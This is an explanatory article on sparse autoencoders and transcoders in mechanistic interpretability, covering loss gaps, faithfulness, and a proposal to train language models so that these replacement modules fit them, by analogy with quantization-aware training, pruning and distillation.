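# Training neural networks so that interpretable approximations of them stay faithful

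## What is an interpretable replacement module, and what is lost when one is inserted?

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations that use numbers called weights, which are learned from examples. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and intermediate result, but a large network has billions of them, and few have an obvious meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, in human terms, what such a network computes. They often replace part of the network with an *interpretable replacement module*, a simpler, more readable component that approximates that part's output, and study the module instead. In practice the module never matches the original part exactly, so the network usually predicts worse with the module inserted, and an explanation that holds for the module may not hold for the part it replaced. Most researchers leave the network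 unchanged and try to build better modules. *Replacement-aware training* also changes the network, so that the modules can approximate it more closely.

### Layers, neurons and superposition

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations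 of the MLP's neurons.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ as two additions. With the token positions left out, they are

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and every later layer takes its input from it. (An error that enters the stream early therefore reaches every later layer too.)

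Some neurons work well as units of explanation, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual suspected cause is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", and the network stores it as a direction in the vector space. A space with $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. This does little harm if each feature is rare, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. In the smallest case the paper discusses, two features share a single dimension. A readout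 with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

The same survey points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network could keep its features at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Either way, researchers have to look for better units than neurons.

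### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, a readable description needs more units than the layer has dimensions, with only a few of them active at once. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies such a description for an activation vector $x$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form as

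$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry is one feature of the SAE (some authors say "latent"), and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimises

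$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training gives up for sparsity. Researchers care about L0, the number of active features per token, but L0 changes in whole steps and so gives no useful gradient. Penalizing the sum instead provides a gradient, but it also shrinks the features that stay active. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

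A *transcoder* has almost the same form and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP and has to produce the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

An SAE approximately reconstructs its input vector, and the network's own MLPs still do the computation. A transcoder replaces an MLP's computation, which makes connections between features much easier to follow. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of two weight vectors. This dot product is the same for every input. By contrast, the path between two SAE features runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the strength of their connection changes with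 the input.

They tested this with a blind exercise on GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters. They picked a transcoder feature at random and, without looking at the texts that activated it, followed its connections backwards to earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in bracketed citations, and found they were right when they checked the texts.

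Both kinds of module trade readability against accuracy. If only a few features are active per token, a person can take in the whole description, but it leaves out detail. With many active features, the reconstruction is good but the description is as unreadable as the original. A larger dictionary of features eases this tradeoff only up to a point, because a module can have few active features and an accurate reconstruction and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a separate feature for each one.

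### The loss gap and two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers measure what is lost by comparing the network's predictions before and after the module is inserted. They usually score predictions by *cross-entropy*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text and expressed in nats. A loss of 2.5 nats means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 8%. The *loss gap* is the increase in this loss when the module is inserted.

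A gap in nats means little without something to compare it with, and the common comparison is with having nothing in that place at all. *Zero ablation* replaces the layer's output with zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over a dataset. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.5 nats, the model with the module 2.7, and the model with the layer zeroed 4.5. The loss gap is 0.2. Zeroing the layer costs 2.0, so the module recovers

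$$\frac{4.5 - 2.7}{4.5 - 2.5} = 90\%$$

of the loss. Now suppose that mean ablation gives a loss of only 3.0, which is plausible, since an average is a better guess than zero. The same module with the same gap then recovers 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%. Shi and colleagues warn that published scores use both baselines and that readers should not compare one with the other.

An average can also hide changes. A module that makes the model worse on one sentence and better on the next may leave the loss where it was. *KL divergence* catches this, because it compares the full set of predicted probabilities before and after. For an original distribution $p$ and a new one $q$ it is

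$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

and it is zero only if the two agree on every possible token. It rewards agreement with the original model, mistakes included, which is what one wants from an imitation.

All of these quantities measure *behavioural faithfulness*, which is whether the model gives nearly the same outputs with the module as without it. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is a stronger property that requires the module to reach its outputs by the same computation as the part it replaces. Two programs can sort a list equally well by different methods, so someone who studied one would be wrong about how the other works. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, that even if one of their modules had zero error on its training data, it might have learned a different function and would then go wrong on unfamiliar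 inputs. They test for mechanistic faithfulness by disturbing the same feature in the replacement and in the original and comparing the effects. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, also distinguish mechanistic faithfulness from usefulness, since a feature can be useful for steering a model even when the explanation of its role is false.

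### How large the loss has been

The best-known figure comes from Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. Inserting the SAE raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation measure, which compares inserting the SAE with zeroing the residual stream. Zeroing destroys almost everything the network has computed up to that point, so even a poor module scores well. The compute figure is more informative because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a rise that looks modest in nats can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

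That result is from 2024, on a model that is now old. Later figures for single modules look much better, partly because the modules were inserted at an easier point in the network. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) put modules on the output of one MLP, which leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. On Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 32 active features per token raised the loss by 1.60%, and their best transcoder raised it by 0.53%. If the base loss were 2.5 nats, those increases would be 0.04 and 0.013 nats.

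Replacing one MLP explains one MLP, however. Someone who wants to follow a computation from the input to the output needs readable modules all the way up, and there the losses are of another order. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the result agreed with the original about the most likely next token in only half of the cases. (They had left out the easy tokens, those that the model predicted with more than 80% confidence, and also those it got wrong.)

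Errors accumulate when several modules are inserted. Researchers normally train each module on activations from the intact network. If there is a module in layer 5, its error shifts the vectors that reach a module in layer 10, making them unlike those the later module was trained on. The later module reconstructs these vectors less accurately than clean ones and adds its own error. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) show how much of the damage arises this way. With their own modules in four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B, the loss rose by at most 0.06 nats when every module received clean activations, but by 0.74 to 1.09 nats when each received activations altered by the earlier modules.

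In the smaller Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs inserted together in four layers did much less harm than the sum of their separate gaps, especially at low L0. A likely reason is that neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so the second module loses information that the first has already lost. Whether the joint gap is larger or smaller than the sum, the gaps of single modules are a poor guide to the gap of a stack.

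### Remedies that leave the network alone

An ordinary SAE minimises the squared error of its reconstruction, which weights a direction by how much it varies, whether or not anything later in the network depends on it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead insert the SAE during training, run the rest of the frozen network, and minimise the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones, plus the usual sparsity penalty. In GPT-2 small, these *end-to-end SAEs* caused less than 45% of the loss increase of ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features per token (L0). For a loss increase of about 0.145 nats, an end-to-end SAE needed 28 active features per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE.

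There was a catch. In the layers after the SAE, the activations differed far more from the original ones than they did with an ordinary SAE. The network arrived at the same predictions by another route, a plain case of behavioural faithfulness without the mechanistic kind. So Braun and colleagues added a further term to the training loss,

$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\big\|_2^2 ,$$

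which penalises the difference between new activations $\hat{a}$ and original activations $a$ in every layer $k$ after the SAE's own layer $l$, in a network of $L$ layers. This brought the later activations back to about where an ordinary SAE leaves them, with 37 active features and a gap of 0.125 nats. End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long. The version without the extra term also yields different features when the training restarts from a different random seed, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that the features belong to the network.

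For transcoders, Paulo and colleagues propose a change of form. With only a few features active, a transcoder can apply only a low-rank linear map to its input, whereas a real MLP applies one of fairly high rank. Their *skip transcoder* adds a full linear map alongside the sparse part:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

The 0.53% figure for Gemma 2 2B comes from this paper. The gain varies considerably, and on Pythia-410M the loss increase fell only from 0.49% with an SAE to 0.43%. On Pythia-160M, plain transcoders did worse than SAEs, and only the skip version did better. The features scored as well as before on automated interpretability tests. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix that nobody has yet interpreted, so some of the accuracy comes from moving computation out of the readable part of the module.

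A more drastic cure is to keep the error. If $h$ is the true activation, $\hat{h} = b + Dz$ the SAE's reconstruction of it and $e = h - \hat{h}$ what the SAE missed, one can add $e$ back after every edit. Changing the features from $z$ to $z'$ then gives, in the notation of Lamsiyah and colleagues,

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

With the error term $e$ included and no edit made, the model's output is unchanged and the loss gap is exactly zero. This is useful for experiments because any change after an edit is due to the edit and not to a bad reconstruction. The zero gap is no evidence that the module is good, since a useless module with a large enough $e$ would also give a zero gap. Ameisen and colleagues use such error terms at every layer of their "local replacement model", which is specific to a single prompt and matches the original model on it by construction. Their diagrams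 show the errors as separate nodes. For a garbled request to write a password-stealing macro, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

Their modules themselves also attack the pile-up of errors. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

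$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the features of layer $\ell'$. One early feature can do work that a stack of separate transcoders would have to hand up from layer to layer, with an error at each step. On one example prompt, the share of influence that ran from the input to the output without touching an error node was 61%, against 37% for separate transcoders with the same total number of features. The shortcut has a price in mechanistic faithfulness. For a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version folded the repeated steps into its earliest layer, and if the real network does go through them, the diagram is wrong about it.

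The most recent of these remedies, the *residualized SAE* of Poduval and colleagues, starts from the observation that a linear formula predicts much of a layer's activation from an earlier layer's. They fit that formula,

$$h^{(m+1)} \approx A_m h^{(m)} + c_m ,$$

and train the later SAE only on what it fails to predict. To reconstruct a layer, they apply the formula to the reconstruction of the previous chosen layer and add the new SAE's output. If an earlier module has shifted the stream in a way that the formula captures, the shift drops out before the next SAE receives its input. In Gemma 2 9B this roughly halved the damage from several SAEs at once, which for ordinary ones had been 1.59 to 2.37 nats. On Pythia-1.4B the method helped only at 160 or more active features per token, and ordinary SAEs did better below that. They also did better on a test of removing one unwanted attribute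 without harming the rest. Even the halved figure is enormous. An extra 0.74 nats cuts the typical probability on the right token by more than half.

### Changing the network instead

More features and better training recipes may narrow these gaps further, but there are signs of a limit. When Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large SAEs, the curves fit substantially better when they included a constant error that does not shrink with width. Shi and colleagues cite a similar fit for Gemma 2 9B, in which about 19% of the variance stays unexplained at any width. Both constants are extrapolations beyond the sizes anyone has trained, and they don't rule out that another method could capture the remainder. One proposed explanation is that part of each activation is dense, meaning that a few active features can't describe it, so a sparse module of any size would miss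 it. Larger networks also need larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy.

All the methods above are *post hoc*. They start when the network is finished, and Braun and colleagues, who come closest to training the two together, still freeze every weight of the original model. If the misfit lies partly in the network, the obvious thing to try is to let the network move too. In the simplest version one trains the network's weights $\theta$ and the module's weights $\phi$ on a joint loss

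$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}(\theta) + \mu\, D\big(f_\theta,\, f_{\theta,\phi}\big),$$

where $D$ is some measure of the difference between the network $f_\theta$ and the same network with the module inserted, $f_{\theta,\phi}$, and $\mu$ sets how much ordinary performance one will pay for a closer match. Training can then move the network away from computations that the module cannot imitate. Engineers have long done much the same for a different kind of approximation, when they prepare a network to run on low-precision numbers.

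## What do quantization, pruning and distillation suggest about training a model for its approximation?

Companies can save money by approximating the neural networks they run. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter, and deleting weights can also reduce the arithmetic. Both make a network less accurate, but doing some of the training with the approximation in place recovers much of the accuracy. Quantization-aware training (QAT) is the most developed technique of this kind, and a 2024 proposal to train language models around transcoders uses almost the same steps.

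### Training with rounded weights

Quantization moves each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. With grid spacing $\Delta$ and $b$ bits per weight, the rounded weight is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(w/\Delta),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\big),$$

where the clamp cuts off values beyond the ends of the grid. Four bits allow 16 values and two bits allow four. Post-training quantization rounds the weights once, after training. QAT rounds them at every training step, and Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, describes a procedure that comes to this:

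1. Keep a full-precision copy of every weight, often called the master weights.
2. For each batch of data, round the master weights and run the network with the rounded ones.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the rounded weights.
4. Apply that gradient to the master weights, as if no rounding had happened.
5. Round again for the next batch. At the end, keep the rounded weights and discard the master copy.

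The master copy is necessary because a single update is usually far smaller than the grid spacing. If the computer stored only rounded weights, rounding would erase most updates. In the master copy, they add up until a weight rounds to the next grid value.

Step 4 is a cheat. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its true derivative is zero and an exact gradient would never move any weight. The *straight-through estimator* treats the rounding as the identity function during the backward pass. That gives the update

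$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q(w)}$$

for weights inside the grid's range, with learning rate $\eta$, and no update outside it. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, who used it for neurons that output only 0 or 1. The same paper calls the estimator clearly biased. For a single layer it has the right sign, but through several layers even the sign may be wrong.

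A network with two weights illustrates the method. Suppose we train it to make $w_1 w_2 = 1$, with the loss $\mathcal{L} = (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights $(0.25, 4)$ and $(1, 1)$ both have zero loss, so the ordinary training objective doesn't favor either. Rounding to whole numbers leaves $(1, 1)$ and its loss unchanged, but turns $(0.25, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$, which has a loss of 1.

If training starts from $(0.25, 4)$ with the rounding in place, the straight-through gradients are

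$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1} \approx 2(0 \cdot 4 - 1)\cdot 4 = -8, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2} \approx 2(0 \cdot 4 - 1)\cdot 0 = 0 .$$

The ordinary gradient at this point is zero for both weights, because the unrounded loss is already zero. The exact gradient of the rounded loss is also zero, because 0.25 still rounds to 0 after a tiny change. Only the straight-through gradient pushes $w_1$ upward, towards a value that doesn't round to 0.

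With a learning rate of 0.01, $w_1$ passes one half after four steps and rounds to 1. The rounded product is then 4, which is too large, so the next update pushes both weights down. $w_1$ then moves back and forth across the rounding boundary, and $w_2$ shrinks a little each time. After roughly 200 steps the rounded weights are $(1, 1)$ and training stops. Krishnamoorthi reports that the master weights in real networks also converge to the boundaries between grid values.

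The master weights in this example end near $(0.51, 1.48)$, and their product is only about 0.75. The approximation's output is now exactly right, but the original's has become wrong. This is fine for engineers, who throw the master weights away, but it is a problem for anyone who wants the approximation to explain the original.

### How much accuracy it recovers

In Krishnamoorthi's tests of image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, quantization-aware training (QAT) helped most where the post hoc approximation, rounding after training, had failed badly. At 8 bits, careful rounding after training already came close to full-precision accuracy, so there was little to gain. With 4-bit weights, the network ResNet-v1-50 classified 54% of images correctly when rounded after training and 73.2% after QAT, compared with 75.2% at full precision. The smaller MobileNet-v1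 went from 0.1% to 65%, compared with 70.9% at full precision. ResNet-v2-152 scored 74% with either method.

Language models show the same pattern. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared methods for storing the weights of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B in 2 bits. At full precision, the model averaged 74.6 on five common-sense reasoning tests. Simple rounding after training reduced the average to 35.7, while the best post-training method reached 64.1 and their own version of QAT reached 71.2. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), a different QAT method also improved 2-bit models, though they still fell short of the same models at higher precision.

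Quantization-aware training (QAT) is now routine. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) reports that about 5,000 steps of QAT reduced the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) caused by 4-bit storage by 54%. In June 2026, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* applied QAT to the next model family and reported better quality than standard post-training quantization.

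Approximating a network after training may also be getting harder. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the error of post-training quantization fell with model size but rose with the amount of training data. *QUASAR* (2026) describes post-training quantization as increasingly brittle on newer models, because rounding errors can accumulate over the long texts that reasoning models work through. Nobody has shown that training a network for longer also increases the error of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. If it does, there will be more reason to change the network itself as new models are trained on more data.

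Liu and colleagues also measured how far QAT moved the weights. At 3 and 4 bits, the total change was 10–20% of the weights' original size, and they describe the network as compensating for the rounding with small adjustments. At 2 bits and below, the change was around 40%, which they call "reconstruction" because the network seemed to form new representations. The loss gaps suggest that a full stack of sparse transcoders is also a drastic approximation, so training for it may well produce a network substantially different from the original.

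### Pruning during training

Pruning permanently sets some weights to zero. A mask $m$ of zeros and ones specifies which weights to keep, and the network uses the products $m_i w_i$ as its weights. A common rule keeps the weights with the largest absolute values. Engineers usually train a dense network, fix the mask, and then train a little more so that the remaining weights can compensate for the removed ones.

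The mask can also change during training. *Accelerated Sparse Neural Training* (Hubara, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that does this and notes its similarity to QAT. The method keeps a dense copy of the weights, computes a new mask at every iteration, runs the network with the pruned weights, and passes the gradients straight through to the dense copy. Removed weights therefore still get updates and can come back. The method also shrinks them a little at each step, because otherwise the mask would keep changing.

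Gradual pruning tightens the mask over time. A common schedule for the share of weights removed at step $t$ out of $T$ is

$$s_t = s_{\text{final}}\left(1 - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^3\right).$$

To reach a final sparsity of 90%, pruning removes about 52% of all weights in the first quarter of the schedule and 79% by the halfway point, then slows down. The early cuts remove weights that hardly matter, and the slower pace later gives the network more time to adapt.

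All of this applies fairly directly to transcoders. The TopK rule is also a mask, except that it acts on activations and changes with every token. The pruning results suggest that networks can adapt to such a hard selection, and that training should start with a large $k$ and lower it gradually.

Ye, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks at Arbitrary Precision and Sparsity*, treat both rounding and pruning as adding an error $\delta$ to a signal inside the network, and ask whether training can tolerate it. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, and they found that straight-through training can diverge at very low precision. Errors from pruning rarely caused divergence. A transcoder's error can be written the same way, as $\text{TC}(x) = \text{MLP}(x) + \delta(x)$, where $\delta(x)$ is not guaranteed to be small.

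Pruning by itself does not make a network readable. Hubara and colleagues cite methods that remove over 80% of the roughly 25 million weights in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Around five million weights remain, and having fewer connections only makes the network easier to understand if the units they connect have a meaning.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network. The loss is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, averaged over tokens. Each example carries more information than it would in ordinary training on text, because the teacher provides a probability for every token in the vocabulary, while the text provides only the token that came next.

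QAT for language models often includes distillation. In *SiLQ* (2025), the unquantized model is the teacher for its own quantized version, and Yvinec and Culliton did the same for Gemma 3. A quantized model trained only on text could learn any predictions that scored well, but distillation keeps its behaviour close to the original model's. Replacement-aware training needs the same constraint if its purpose is to explain a model that people already use.

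Transcoder training is also distillation, on the scale of one layer, with the MLP as the teacher and squared error in place of KL divergence. But the student may not acquire the teacher's internal organisation. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose sparse MLPs have readable neurons, and distilled one of these MLPs into an ordinary dense one. Each dense neuron was a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons. The dense student reproduced the function in different units, so it was faithful to the teacher's behaviour but not to its mechanism.

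### The 2024 proposal

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda announced their transcoders on the web forum LessWrong at the end of April 2024. In May a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, asked what would happen if transcoders guided pretraining the way rounding guides QAT. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders would correspond to rounding the full-precision weights. Nesov was optimistic because models quantized to very few bits get much closer to full-precision loss if their training has included the quantization.

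In *All of Philippe Chlenski's Comments + Replies*, Chlenski thought the idea could work but had three worries. Nobody knew how a transcoder behaves while the MLP it imitates is still changing. Replacing many MLPs at once did far more damage than replacing one, and replacing them one at a time would mean restarting the forward pass at every layer. And if the transcoders learned to predict the next token, they might lose their interpretability and go back to superposition.

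Replacing all the MLPs in GPT-2 small with transcoders raised the loss from 3.59 to 4.23 nats, which supported the worry about many replacements. Nesov replied that this might be weak evidence, because quantizing a finished model to very few bits also ruins its performance, yet training with the quantization works.

On interpretability, Nesov replied that Chlenski had misread the setup. The next-token loss would train only the MLPs, in search of ones whose transcoders predict text well. The transcoders would keep their local objective of imitating the MLPs with few active features. Nesov agreed that the moving target was the main technical hurdle, and guessed that occasional jumps from one transcoder to another might do no harm.

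Chlenski accepted the correction. The remaining work seemed to be engineering, probably tractable but expensive, and Chlenski hoped someone with the computing budget would try it.

### The proposal as an algorithm

The exchange does not give a full procedure. One possible procedure, described below, gives each layer $l$ an MLP $M_l$ with weights $\theta_l$ and a transcoder $T_l$ with weights $\phi_l$.

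1. Fit a transcoder to each MLP, either near the start of pretraining or at some later point.
2. Run a batch of text through the network with $T_l$ in place of $M_l$ in every layer. Call the input that arrives at layer $l$'s transcoder $x_l$, and compute $M_l(x_l)$ on the side.
3. Compute the next-token loss and propagate its gradient backwards. At the output of each transcoder, pass the gradient to the MLP, and update $\theta_l$ as if the MLP had produced that output. Update the attention layers and the embeddings as usual.
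4. Update $\phi_l$, for one or more steps, on the usual transcoder loss of Dunefsky and colleagues, with $M_l(x_l)$ as a fixed target. Let no gradient from the next-token loss reach $\phi_l$.
5. Go on to the next batch.

All the transcoders are in place together, so the forward pass never has to restart. Each one is also trained on inputs that earlier transcoders have altered. In the stacks of sparse autoencoders that Poduval and colleagues tested, much of the damage came from modules trained only on clean inputs, and this procedure removes that mismatch between training and use.

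### How a gradient can reach an MLP through its transcoder

Step 3 is the straight-through estimator on the scale of a layer. In code it takes one line. Let $\text{sg}[\cdot]$ stand for "stop gradient", an operation that returns its input unchanged but that the backward pass treats as a constant. The layer's output is

$$y = M_\theta(x) + \text{sg}\big[T_\phi(x) - M_\theta(x)\big].$$

The MLP terms cancel in the forward pass and leave $T_\phi(x)$. In the backward pass the bracket is a constant, so the derivative is the MLP's. QAT uses the same construction, with $Q(w)$ written as $w + \text{sg}[Q(w) - w]$.

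For rounding, the pretence is wrong at each point but about right on average, because when $w$ moves by one full grid step, $Q(w)$ does too. The matching assumption for a transcoder is that whenever the MLP changes, the transcoder will soon change by the same amount. Sometimes it can't, because the new behaviour would need more active features than the transcoder is allowed.

A more honest gradient would account for how the transcoder learns. Suppose the transcoder takes one step of size $\eta$ on its squared error, with its inputs held fixed. Stack the outputs for a whole batch into one long vector. Write $J_\theta$ and $J_\phi$ for the derivatives of the MLP's and the transcoder's outputs with respect to their own weights, and $g$ for the gradient of the next-token loss at the transcoder's outputs. Then the two candidate gradients for the MLP are

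$$\text{straight-through: } g^\top J_\theta, \qquad \text{one-step look-ahead: } 2\eta\, g^\top J_\phi J_\phi^\top J_\theta .$$

The extra matrix $J_\phi J_\phi^\top$ measures how much the transcoder's outputs move when its targets move. If the transcoder can't copy a change, multiplying that change by the matrix gives nearly zero, so training pushes the MLP almost not at all toward making it. This is closer to what Nesov asked for, a search for MLPs whose transcoders predict well. It also takes more compute, because each update of the MLP has to differentiate through an update of the transcoder. Another drawback is that a single update only crudely approximates fitting the transcoder properly.

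One can also replace the next-token loss here with a penalty $\mu\|M_\theta(x) - T_\phi(x)\|_2^2$ whose gradient goes to the MLP. This gradient is exact and pulls the MLP towards whatever its transcoder already computes. On its own, the penalty is trivially minimized when both modules output zero, so it needs an ordinary next-token loss beside it that runs through the MLPs.

### Which modules should learn from the prediction loss

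In Nesov's version only the MLPs do. A transcoder is then trained only to be a sparse imitation, so it should stay about as readable as a post hoc one. But during training the text passes through the transcoders and never through the MLPs, so nothing directly ensures that the network works with its MLPs in place. If the imitation is poor, training could produce good transcoders but MLPs that predict badly by themselves, just as the master weights in the two-weight example ended at a product of 0.75.

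How to train therefore depends on which network people plan to run afterwards. If they run the one with transcoders, they can discard the MLPs after training, and the transcoders don't need to be faithful to them. If they run the one with MLPs, perhaps because it takes less compute or is more accurate, training must also include ordinary forward passes through the MLPs and a penalty on the difference between the two networks, as in the joint loss at the end of the previous section.

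If only the transcoders learn from the prediction loss, the MLPs become unnecessary, and the result is a language model with sparse MLPs. Chlenski feared that such a model would return to superposition. Korznikov and colleagues provide a small test with a five-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons and a TopK rule that lets only eight be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and then used it to tell texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same prediction loss and 50% for guessing. For a dense model with equally many neurons, it was right 66.7% of the time, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width.

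So training for prediction can leave a model readable, at least when the limit on active neurons is strict and the texts are simple. TinyStories covers far fewer ideas than the internet does. On harder text, giving one neuron several meanings improves prediction more, and eight active neurons may be too few.

Training both kinds of module on the prediction loss is the easiest version to build, because every gradient is exact and the transcoder never has to wait for the MLP. It is also the version most likely to go wrong, because both can change and may settle on a computation that predicts well but that no person can follow. In the end-to-end sparse autoencoders of Braun and colleagues, only the autoencoder could change, and it still reached the right predictions through a different computation until an extra penalty discouraged this. If the network is trained too, the two things such a penalty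 compares can drift together.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of Nesov's procedure at the scale of a modern language model. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* uses similar components in large-scale pretraining, but its aim is efficiency. It takes features from an already trained sparse autoencoder, trains a new model to predict them alongside the next token, and mixes the predicted features into the new model's internal vectors. The new model learned more from the same amount of text, but the experiment doesn't test whether sparse modules fit the resulting network any better.

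### Where the comparison with quantization is weak

A quantizer takes almost no compute and is always up to date, because a formula gives each master weight's rounded value as soon as the weight changes. Within the grid's range, the error is at most half a grid step. Some versions of QAT, including SiLQ, also learn the grid spacing, but this adds only a few parameters for a large matrix.

Transcoders are large and have to be trained. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) fitted them to the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer and 128 active at a time, in four passes over 10 billion tokens of text. Each layer's transcoder has two matrices of 4,096 by 131,072, or about 1.07 billion weights. The transcoders for all 32 layers have 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model itself. They were fitted to a fixed model, whereas in Nesov's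 scheme they would have to track a model that changes at every step.

Suppose an MLP's outputs drift by a distance $v$ per training step in a steady direction, and its transcoder closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining gap per step. The gap then settles at roughly $v/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the transcoder stays about a hundred steps of drift behind the MLP. The gap can be reduced by updating the transcoder several times for each update of the MLP, or by starting late, when the learning rate is low and $v$ is small. Results from QAT also suggest starting late, since Liu and colleagues got their best results with about the last tenth of training under quantization.

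Quantization error also differs from transcoder error in how it depends on the input. Rounding the weights causes the same distortion on every input, and training can learn to offset it. A transcoder's error changes with the input, because different features are missing each time. Krishnamoorthi reports a comparable case, rounding the activations, where the errors also vary from image to image. For ResNet-v1-50, QAT with 4-bit activations raised accuracy from 36% to 58%, whereas with 4-bit weights it reached 73.2%. Krishnamoorthi suspects that networks compensate better for a fixed distortion, but warns that the comparison is not quite fair, because the weights had a finer choice of grids. If the suspicion is right, transcoder-aware training should help but still leave a larger gap than the best quantization results suggest.

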